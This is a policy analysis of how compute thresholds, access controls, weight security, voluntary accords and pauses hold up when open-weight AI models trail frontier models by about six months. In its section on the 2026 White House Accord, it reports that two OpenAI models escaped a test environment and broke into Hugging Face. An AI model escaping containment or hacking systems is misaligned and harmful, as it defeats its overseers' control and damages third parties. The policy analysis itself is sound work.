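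### Six rules that use a compute threshold

| Rule | Threshold | Further test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | over 10²⁶ FLOP | none | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | over 10²⁵ FLOP | the Commission can add models below the line | in force, with duties for these models since August 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | over 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | none | vetoed September 2024 |
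| California SB 53 | over 10²⁶ FLOP | over $500 million in revenue for the heavier duties | in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | over 10²⁶ FLOP | same as SB 53 | takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | over 10²⁶ FLOP | same as SB 53 | takes effect January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

President Biden's executive order on AI required companies that trained models above 10²⁶ FLOP to report to the federal government on their training runs, the security of their weights and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³. The order did not stop anyone from releasing a model, so a short lag between open-weight and frontier models did little to undermine it. State law still uses the 10²⁶ figure, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. Trump revoked the order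 on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. DeepSeek published R1 the same day, too late to have prompted the repeal, which the Republican platform had promised the previous July.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, though the provider may argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. Providers of other general-purpose models have lighter duties, and those with open-source models are exempt from some of these, chiefly technical documentation. The exemption ends if the model poses systemic risk, so providers of open and closed models above the threshold have the same main duties. The exemption also depends on the licence, and a licence that requires some large hosting firms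 to sign a separate agreement may not qualify.

California's SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and at least $100 million to train. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, it would also have covered modified versions on which someone else had spent $10 million or more. Developers would have had to have a way to switch their models off and send safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable for harm. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), the liability and shutdown rules covered models that developers "directly control", which would exclude downloaded copies.

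Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a test based on cost and scale could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller models might be equally or more dangerous. This resembles the argument from a short lag, but Newsom was writing about "smaller, specialized models", not general ones that catch up, and he did not mention open weights. He also objected that the bill ignored how people use a system, and stressed how many leading AI companies were Californian. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which had the same 10²⁶ threshold but not the liability provisions or shutdown requirement, so he evidently accepted the threshold itself. The weight of the duties and the industry's resistance to them seem to explain the two decisions better than the threshold does.

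California's SB 53 (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires every developer above the compute threshold to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. Developers must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report to the state, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. Catastrophic risk means the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon that a model helped to make, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

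The legislature treated models behind the frontier as safe enough for now. It wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but conceded that their models might pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and require another law.

One part of the definition works well even when the lag is short. The law excludes the risk from information that a model gives out if the public can already get it "from a source other than a foundation model". The developer of a closed model therefore cannot discount a risk because an open-weight model gives the same answer. Under the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues it could, and within about half a year it could do so for most of what a frontier model can do.

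**The RAISE Act.** New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature first passed, was the only one of the six to mention distillation. It covered models above 10²⁶ FLOP that cost more than $100 million in compute, and models distilled from those at a compute cost of more than $5 million. The second threshold is close to the $5.58 million cost of DeepSeek's famous training run, but the clause would not have reached many low-cost followers, because the duties fell only on a "large developer" that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. The clause would mostly have covered the smaller models that leading companies distil from their own large ones.

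Last-minute negotiations removed distilled models from New York's RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test and cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The final version also drops a ban on releasing models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It is close to California's SB 53, though developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

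Illinois's SB 315 copied most of the other two laws in July 2026 and added a yearly independent audit for large developers. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the company and can see unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The audit checks whether the company follows the law, including its own safety plan. This gives the state better evidence about the leading companies, but no evidence about developers below the threshold.

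The federal government may still remove these laws for reasons unrelated to the lag. A December 2025 executive order criticised burdensome state AI rules, and on 9 January 2026 the Justice Department announced a task force to challenge them in court. Alston & Bird, a law firm, thinks the RAISE Act could be a target.

### Where the models fall

Dividing Epoch AI's estimates of training compute by the two thresholds gives the following:

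| Model | Weights public | Estimated FLOP | Share of EU line | Share of US line | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | no | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 210% | 21% | 125.96 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | yes | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 42% | 4.2% | 146.46 |
| Grok 4 | no | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 5,000% | 500% | 147.43 |
| Kimi K2.5 | yes | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 58% | 5.8% | 148.22 |
| GPT-5 | no | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 660% | 66% | 150.00 |

The EU compute threshold covers GPT-4 but not DeepSeek-V3.2, which scores 20 points higher. Only Grok 4 exceeds the US threshold, and it scores between two open-weight models trained with about a hundredth as much compute.

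GPT-5 was the best public model when OpenAI released it, but on this estimate SB 53 would not treat a model like it as a frontier model. The estimate is speculative, and GPT-5 would be above the threshold if the true figure were just over one and a half times as high. The state laws also count compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is especially hard for outsiders to estimate.

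Kimi K3, the stronger open-weight model of July 2026, is not in Epoch AI's table, but a rough minimum for its training compute can be calculated. It activates 16 of 896 experts, or one in 56, which would be about 50 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights. If Moonshot trained it on 20 trillion tokens, the figure its executive used when describing its efficiency, then at six operations per active weight per token the run took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Weights outside the experts are always active, and reinforcement learning adds more compute, so K3 could be on either side of the EU line. Reaching the American line would take about seventeen times the minimum.

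A fixed threshold misses such models because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. Training GPT-5 took 6.6 times the EU threshold. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, as Moonshot claims, a developer could train a model of the same ability below the threshold about two years after GPT-5's release. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 in under six months, using 58% of the threshold, which is faster than efficiency gains alone would explain.

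### Raising the threshold or lowering it

Toner and Fist noted in 2023 that people used "frontier AI" to mean either the models at the cutting edge or any model above a certain level of risk. A regulator that wants to cover only the cutting edge has to raise the compute threshold as leading companies spend more, while one that wants to cover all models that can do dangerous things has to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

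Anderljung and colleagues used the second sense and wanted a threshold that fell according to a formula. If it had started at 10²⁶ in July 2023 and fallen 2.5-fold a year, it would have been about 1.5 × 10²⁵ by August 2025, and GPT-5 would have been well above it. By December 2025 it would have been about 1.1 × 10²⁵, still more than twice DeepSeek-V3.2's estimated compute. It would have reached V3.2's level only around the end of 2026, a year after DeepSeek published the weights. A threshold that falls at the rate average efficiency improves does not cover a developer who is more efficient than average or who learns from someone else's model.

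Lowering the threshold much further creates another problem, because compute does not separate stronger models from weaker ones at 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The open-weight models in that range in Epoch AI's table score from 140.79 (OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) to 148.22 (Kimi K2.5). A threshold low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would therefore also cover many models that nobody needs to worry about.

The American laws make the threshold more likely to rise than fall. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes each year, starting by 1 January 2027, so that the definition stays limited to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The department must consult open-source developers, among others, and favour tests that a company can apply before training and that outsiders can check. These changes could exempt more developers behind the frontier but would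 bring in few, if any. Growth in the number of models above the threshold will also create practical pressure to raise it. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just under it. Toner and Fist compare this to the rule that American banks must report transactions above $10,000, which led people to split large sums into smaller ones. A developer could avoid a compute threshold by spending most of its compute on a large model it never releases, then distilling that into a smaller one. The state laws count the compute used for a model's original training run and any later changes to it, but do not clearly count the compute used to train the larger model it was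 distilled from.

### Why revenue tests miss publishers abroad

Under the state laws, revenue matters only once a developer has crossed the compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Current estimates put most Chinese open-weight models below that threshold, so the laws would not apply to them, whatever the publisher's revenue. The revenue test would matter if those developers began training with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

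The $500 million revenue test measures a company's size, which has little to do with how dangerous a published model is. Meta, Amazon and Alibaba all take in far more than that each year, so the heavier duties would apply to them. A start-up that publishes its weights may fall below the threshold, because much of the money its model earns goes to the firms that host it. The RAISE Act does not count firms that only host or build on someone else's model as frontier developers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). An American company could therefore earn money from a powerful foreign model while neither it nor the developer had to publish a risk assessment.

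The laws formally cover foreign developers. Crowell & Moring notes that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, and publishing weights counts as making a model available. But a developer below the revenue line would have to provide little more than a contact address, some basic facts about the model, and reports of incidents it discovers. It may not discover many incidents, because it cannot monitor copies running on other people's machines. New York's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one could ignore even these duties without risking a fine under the Act. Even if a state won a case against a foreign publisher, it could not recall the weights.

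The revenue test protects small American companies from paperwork, as intended. It would be a poor way to choose which models to ask about if the aim were to learn about every model that could cause a catastrophe.

### Replies in defence of thresholds

Lennart Heim, who had co-written the 2023 paper on compute efficiency, and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that compute is the best available first filter because it correlates with capability and risk, regulators can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it. They accepted that it is an imperfect proxy for risk, so they thought crossing the threshold should lead to notification and testing, and the test results should decide which safeguards a model needs. They also thought regulators should update the thresholds and add other measures over time.

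Using a compute threshold as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds include harmless models, because later tests can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models below the threshold, which never reach those tests. A first filter needs to be paired with another way to select these models for testing, which the three state laws don't provide.

Defenders also argue that new capabilities will still appear first in very large models, so the rules will apply when it matters most. Toner and Fist expected this in 2023 if AI development continued along the same lines, but warned that new methods might use less compute. The record supports the argument better for the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP than for the US threshold of 10²⁶. GPT-4 and GPT-5 were each the strongest public model when they came out, and both were well above the EU threshold. But if Epoch AI's estimates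 are right, GPT-5 was below the US threshold and beat Grok 4 with less than a seventh of its compute.

Legislators can move a threshold, but they have been slow compared with open-weight developers. SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025 and took effect almost a year later. In that time the best open-weight score on ECI rose from DeepSeek-V3's 133.13 to DeepSeek-V3.2's 146.46. California's department can only recommend a change, which the legislature would have to pass. New York's regulator will make its first recommendations in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, without a new law.

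Unlike the American laws, the EU's rules also let the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider benchmark results, the model's size and the number of business users, criteria similar to the extra ones that Toner and Fist's workshops listed. DeepSeek-V3.2 would have been a reasonable candidate based on its benchmark results. User numbers are less helpful, because nobody can count the people running downloaded copies. The larger difficulty is that the Commission will usually learn how capable an open-weight model is after its release, when the developer can no longer add safeguards to downloaded copies. Designation would therefore mostly affect what the developer does with its next model.

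## Access controls, weight security, voluntary commitments and pauses

American frontier laws mostly require the leading companies to describe how they handle dangerous models, but let the companies decide how to do so. In practice the companies monitor their users, secure their weights, sign commitments with governments and debate whether to pause. How much a short lag weakens each of these measures depends on the measure's purpose. Measures meant to keep a capability from the public work for about as long as the lag lasts, but it is worth stopping a company's own systems from causing harm whatever anyone else releases.

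### Monitoring and banning users

Monitoring users and banning those who misuse a model protects other people only until a banned user can find a comparable model elsewhere. Open-weight models matched GPT-4 about 16 months after its release. In early 2026, the measured lag was about six months, or four to seven months for hacking.

Access controls never become entirely ineffective, because closed models keep improving. At any date, they restrict the abilities that the best closed model has and the best open-weight model lacks. On 28 May 2026 that gap was nearly 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about two-fifths of the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A banned user loses those abilities but can get the rest by switching to an open-weight model.

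Anthropic applied the strictest form of access control to Claude Mythos Preview, admitting only selected defenders of important software. Andrew Strait, a senior official at UK AISI, warned that open models might be only five to seven months behind, and AISI expected them to match Mythos's hacking skills within months (Figueiredo, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, 4 June 2026). Ten weeks after that report, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which built complete exploits on ExploitBench about as often as Mythos Preview. Anthropic's restriction had kept that ability scarce for four to five months.

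Someone who switches to a large open-weight model such as Kimi K3 usually has to use a hosting firm, which can also log requests and close accounts. But several firms host K3, and a determined user can choose the most careless one. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the administration considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. The order would not have affected someone running a smaller model at home.

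Monitoring also helps to preserve the lag. Shevlane's 2022 account of structured access included controls to stop users from reproducing a model, and these matter more now that trailing developers may be distilling the leading models. In April 2026 the White House's science and technology office promised to promote information-sharing among American developers and help them detect unauthorised extraction, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026). Bans are an incomplete defence against distillation, as Anthropic found when it traced such campaigns to thousands of fraudulent accounts.

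### Identity checks by cloud providers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check who is using it, based on the identity checks banks use against money laundering. A cloud provider would verify a large customer's legal identity, directors and ultimate owners, keep records, and report customers who fitted a high-risk profile, such as those with close ties to a country of concern.

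Only customers above a threshold of computation would face the checks. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4, which would have caught a handful of models in 2023. The provider already has the figure it needs, because it bills by the chip-hour. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as in the example in the first section, Epoch AI's estimates convert as follows:

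| Job | Chip-hours | Share of a GPT-4-sized threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-4 | 14.6 million | 100% |
| Training Kimi K2.5 | 4.0 million | 28% |
| Running Kimi K3 on 64 chips for a month | 46,000 | 0.3% |

The scheme as proposed would therefore have missed the training of every strong open-weight model in Epoch AI's table, including Kimi K2.5. Egan and Heim did expect to revise the threshold as training became more efficient. A threshold one quarter as high would cover a training run the size of K2.5's, but it would still be nearly 80 times the monthly compute use of someone who has downloaded K3. That person would look like any other business customer. Egan and Heim's proposal did not cover running finished models, and they wanted other safeguards for dangerous models that take little compute to train.

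Cloud providers know who a customer is, how many chips it rents, for how long, and how the chips are wired together, which often distinguishes training a model from running one. They cannot easily tell the purpose of a training run, because a customer can describe its project falsely and some providers sell "confidential" computing designed to prevent them from inspecting the customer's data. A provider could therefore warn the government that a company had begun an unusually large run, but would have to take the company's word on whether it meant to publish the weights.

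That warning would be more useful if the lag were short, because a government with only a few months to prepare would benefit from learning about a strong open-weight model while it is still in training. The government would get the warning only if the developer rented from a participating provider. A company that trains on its own chips in China would fall outside the scheme, and so might one that rents in a third country, as the White House alleged Moonshot AI had done in Thailand. Egan and Heim thought the scheme would need international partners to stay effective.

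They also preferred controlling cloud access to controlling chip sales, because a provider can shut off a cloud account at any time, but a government cannot take back an exported chip. Released weights cannot be taken back either. The banking precedent suggests that enforcement would matter more than the rule. American regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

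### Protecting weights from theft

Access controls give no protection against someone who has stolen the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied how AI companies could prevent such theft. It interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies, and focused on the weights because so much of a model's cost goes into producing them. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. A thief with the weights would also need to know the model's architecture and have enough computing power to run it. RAND thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and could possibly be deduced from them. It estimated that running the model would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so $1,000 would buy at least 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words. The company could not monitor this use, and the thief could remove any refusals.

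According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report describes 38 distinct ways of stealing weights and five levels of security against attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-funded state agencies. Irregular, which later tested GLM-5.3, has an interest in the subject, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, helped write the report. Sella Nevo, who also helped write it, told VentureBeat that his main concern was future models, and that it was plausible they would matter greatly to national security within two years. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview about two years later.

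A short lag gives thieves less reason to steal a model. Someone who wants a model that can find software flaws can wait half a year and download one, without the expense of breaking into a well-defended company or the risk of getting caught. If a stolen model is worth a fixed amount per month until an open-weight equal appears, cutting the lag from 16 months to six cuts the theft's value by more than 60%. RAND accepted the extreme version of this argument when it left published models out of its study, reasoning that nobody gains by guarding particular copies of a file that everyone can have.

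Each month of access to a stolen model may have become more valuable, though. In July 2026 Mythos Preview was still far ahead of GLM-5.2 at building exploits. An attacker with Mythos could have used abilities that most defenders had not yet prepared for, and a few months are enough to do a lot of damage. A thief may also steal a model before its release, when open-weight models will take longest to catch up.

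Theft can also shorten the lag for everyone. A rival could train its own model on the stolen model's full probabilities for every word, which are more informative than the single answers an API returns, and Anthropic or OpenAI could not stop it by banning accounts. A thief might also post the files publicly, as someone did with LLaMA. Measured lags are short partly because some companies choose to publish their weights, but they would be shorter still if nobody guarded the closed ones.

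On balance, a short lag weakens the case for guarding older models far more than the case for guarding new ones. Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, so stealing GPT-5 after that would have hurt OpenAI more than the public. The public's interest in securing unreleased models has hardly changed, but companies may have less commercial reason to protect them, since a six-month lead earns less than a sixteen-month one. That is a reason for governments not to leave the level of security entirely to companies.

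### Undertakings and signatories

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House to test new models inside and outside the company, share information about risks, and protect unreleased weights. The commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful than any then available, so they did not apply to Llama 2, which Meta had published three days earlier. *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia and Stability AI, which published the weights of its image generators.

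In the next round, at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others agreed to set risk thresholds and to halt development of models they could not make safe, as ITPro's *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* reported. Zhipu AI, the Chinese company now known as Z.ai, also signed. Its signature is the clearest case of a strong open-weight developer accepting such a promise. Two years later, it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for a planned two weeks because of the model's hacking ability. This was a small step in the promised direction, but neither its announcement nor the pledge states what Z.ai would do if two weeks were not enough.

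President Trump's version, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, came on 29 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella attended the meeting but did not sign. Each signatory company undertakes to monitor its models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of all this. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the Accord does not ask for legislation now and only allows that the commitments might become law "over time".

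| Developer | Signed in 2023 | Signed the 2026 Accord | A strong open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | yes | yes | Muse Spark 1.2 |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | gpt-oss-120b |
| Amazon | yes | no | Ergo |
| Moonshot AI | no | no | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | no | no | GLM-5.3 |
| DeepSeek | no | no | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Alibaba | no | no | Qwen3 |

None of the four Chinese companies signed either American document, and they have published most of the strongest open-weight models since 2025. Companies that sign can still publish weights. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 sixteen days after Zuckerberg signed the Accord. The promised controls during training, the audit and the board committee can cover a model that the company intends to publish, but the company cannot monitor deployment once other people are running their own copies.

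The short lag weakens the Accord less than this suggests, because much of it is about accidents. The companies promised controls to stop their models from hacking into systems or gaining unintended access. That July, two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions on the internet between 9 and 13 July, according to a Hugging Face analysis described by Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. Such an accident does the same harm whether or not a Chinese company has published an equally capable model.

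The Accord's weakness is that nobody can enforce it. On 3 December, administration officials and the six companies set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will "aim" to have the board committees meet by the same January date.

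### The exemption for open models

The administration has a separate scheme for testing models before release. A June 2026 presidential order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to write a classified test of hacking ability, and to design a framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' early access to the most capable models. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) stresses that giving this access is voluntary.

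On 4 August officials previewed the framework for the industry. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), relying on people briefed on the meetings, reported that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, and that it explicitly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that officials told American companies their Chinese competitors' open-weight models would not face testing. Mitchell's sources said the administration was considering whether to extend the scheme to open models later. The White House was still keeping the text secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so these accounts rely on people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

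An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai gives a practical reason for the exemption: OpenAI and similar companies control their weights and release dates, which makes early testing feasible, while nobody controls weights that people have already downloaded. This is a good reason not to test open models after publication, but a poor reason not to test them beforehand, when the publisher still controls the weights and the release date. UK AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published its weights, even though the developer was Chinese and the hosting arrangements were awkward. Early testing is also more valuable for an open model because its developer cannot recall it after release.

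Politics better explains the exemption for open models. A voluntary scheme works on companies that want the government's goodwill, and one of Axios' sources said "China doesn't care" about that. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a few closed companies dominating AI than of competition from Chinese models. An administration with those priorities would probably have exempted open models even if they had been two years behind.

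Under the exemption, a closed developer with a six-month lead over open models gives up about a sixth of that lead by accepting a 30-day review, while an open-weight developer that matches its model gives up nothing. The government still learns from each review what open models will probably be able to do about half a year later, and it would learn more if it could also check that prediction.

### What a pause is worth

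A company that finds its next model dangerous could stop and work on safeguards. The usual objection is that its rivals would carry on. Suppose the company pauses for *P* months, and the nearest developer that does not pause is *d* months behind it. Then the pause delays the next level of ability by

min(*P*, *d*),

which means whichever of the two is smaller. If the company leads its nearest closed rival by two months and the best open-weight model by six, then:

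| Who pauses | Length of pause | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leader alone | 1 month | 1 month |
| The leader alone | 4 months | 2 months |
| All the closed developers | 4 months | 4 months |
| All the closed developers | 12 months | 6 months |

The open-weight lag hardly matters to a company that holds back alone, because another closed developer will usually reach the same capability before open-weight models do. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both large jumps in hacking ability, appeared in the same month, so if either company had held back alone, the other would still have made its jump. The lag limits how long a pause can delay a capability only when the closed developers pause together.

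The formula assumes that everyone else keeps up the same pace, which is doubtful for followers. Open-weight developers copy the leaders' methods and may train on their models' outputs, so with nothing new to copy they might slow down, and the delay could exceed *d*. After catching up, they would also have to find the next advance with about a tenth of the leaders' compute. A long joint pause would therefore probably slow frontier progress for longer than the lag, but it could not stop it.

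A pause can also have a purpose that the formula leaves out. If a company's agents have begun breaking out of their test environments, stopping to repair the controls prevents accidents that only that company would cause, regardless of its rivals' progress.

Anthropic and OpenAI now have safety policies that depend partly on what competitors do. Anthropic used to promise to stop development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that under the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework adopted in April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, but only after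 confirming that the risk has changed and announcing the adjustment.

Open-weight releases affect the two clauses differently. If a significant lead means a year, no company has had one over open-weight models since early 2025. Closed rivals were even closer, though, and they alone would have been enough to make Anthropic's old promise ineffective. OpenAI's clause fits open-weight developers better, because Z.ai's publication of a model that builds exploits and refuses few requests is the sort of event it describes. The clause follows the same reasoning as the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues.

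Because a pause by one company achieves so little, the calls in 2026 were for a joint slowdown. After the Hugging Face break-in, a letter asked the US government to help. Fortune (2026) explained that no company could credibly slow down alone, so the laboratories wanted neutral, government-backed rules that would bind every company at once and allow a slowdown to be verified. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which, according to the news agency ANI, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, then cooperating globally. American companies could take the first two steps by themselves, but Moonshot AI or Z.ai would probably join only through the third.

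Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, complained that month that the debate had given open-weight models "surprisingly little attention". He thinks an agreement with China is more likely if both countries publish strong open-weight models, because each would then be limiting something of its own. If the United States proposed limits on a kind of model it barely made, China could see them as an attempt to cripple its industry. However, more American open-weight models near the frontier would shorten the lag, and so reduce the delay that closed developers could achieve by pausing before an agreement exists.

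Competition law is another obstacle. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over their alleged coordination to "pace" development, and the Accord's regular meetings on standards may raise similar questions. American laboratories have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes granting it only to laboratories that regularly publish capable open-weight models, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. This would make cooperation easier and give the public strong open models sooner. Whether it made a joint pause more or less useful would depend mostly on how old the published models were.

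### The measures compared

| Measure | What it assumed | Effect of a short lag | Other causes of decline | Remaining use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and bans | A banned user has no equal alternative | Large: protection lasts about 6 months, against 16 for GPT-4 | Jailbreaks, fraudulent accounts | Controls the newest abilities, hinders distillation |
| Identity checks by cloud providers | Dangerous models need very large rented training runs | Moderate: strong open-weight models fall below a GPT-4-sized threshold, and running them is invisible | Training in China or on a company's own chips, weak enforcement | Early warning of large training runs |
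| Weight security | Thieves cannot get the same ability elsewhere | Large for older models, small for new and unreleased ones | Companies' commercial reasons to pay for it may shrink | Protects unreleased models, keeps the lag from shrinking |
| Voluntary commitments | The companies that matter will sign | Moderate: the main Chinese publishers have not signed the American ones | No penalties, change of government | Prevents accidents inside the companies that sign |
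| Government testing before release | Dangerous abilities appear first in closed models | Small: results still show what is coming | Voluntary, secret, and closed to open models by choice | Forecasts what open-weight models will do next |
| Pause by one company | Rivals are far behind | Small: closed rivals usually arrive first | Commercial pressure, weaker company promises | Time to repair a company's own controls |
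| Joint pause by closed developers | Everyone else is far behind | Large: about 6 months before others catch up, perhaps more if they slow down | Antitrust suits, no way yet to verify it | Time to prepare defences or negotiate |

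## What to do when the lag is measured in months

With open-weight models about half a year behind, closed developers can keep a dangerous ability scarce only for months. People who accept this disagree about what to do. Some would use the months to strengthen defences. Others would try to lengthen the lag by limiting dangerous releases or punishing companies that copy American models. Others want the United States to publish more open-weight models, and a few developers are trying to build safeguards that keep working after a model's weights are published. Many people support more than one of these responses.

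### Preparing while there is time

Helen Toner co-wrote the 2023 article that put Chinese language models at least two or three years behind American ones. In 2025 she argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against trying to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation indefinitely. She distinguished frontier targets, which are the best models at any given time, from fixed-capability targets, which are particular abilities such as helping a novice attack a power grid. A government can find frontier models by looking for enormous computing clusters. But the cost of reaching a fixed capability falls every year, so a government that wants to keep it scarce has to watch more and more people.

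She compared this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large plot of land had enough in the soil. Real nuclear controls were costly even without that problem, and they had a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, that doesn't exist for someone copying a file of weights. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* counts inspectors, treaties, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation among the costs, and attributes what success there was to that bottleneck.

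Toner proposed instead treating the lag as what she called an "adaptation buffer", a window for preparation. Governments would use it to teach the operators of critical infrastructure what to expect, get the newest models into defensive software, and plan how to recover from a large attack. In biology, they might screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She offered these as illustrations, since she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biology.

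Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar argument in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), which Lennart Heim and Markus Anderljung co-wrote after helping to write the 2023 case for overseeing a few large developers. They observed that controlling which systems people build, and who gets them, becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. Such controls block good uses along with bad ones. The group urged governments to also work on reducing the harm expected from an AI capability once a given number of people have it.

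Preparation works only if the lag is longer than the defences take to build, and Toner conceded that it might not be. She worried that several threats could arrive together, or that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already had much better at hacking. Something close to the second happened in August 2026, when Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 by further training the base model behind GLM-5.2, whose weights had been public for two months. Any other group with enough compute and skill could have tried the same with the downloaded files. A lag measured between releases doesn't account for sudden improvements to models people already have.

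She therefore also favoured short delays to open releases, and better forecasting, which lengthens the buffer by starting it sooner. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already started for models that help novices make known pathogens. Nobody can say how much of that buffer remains, because no institute has published an estimate of the lag for biology.

### Giving defenders the best models first

The most developed form of preparation is to let defenders use a new closed model before attackers can download an equally capable one. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Reports of software flaws rose sharply after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs* reports Epoch AI's view that the jump reflects discoveries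 made with AI, and says Daybreak is probably adding to it.

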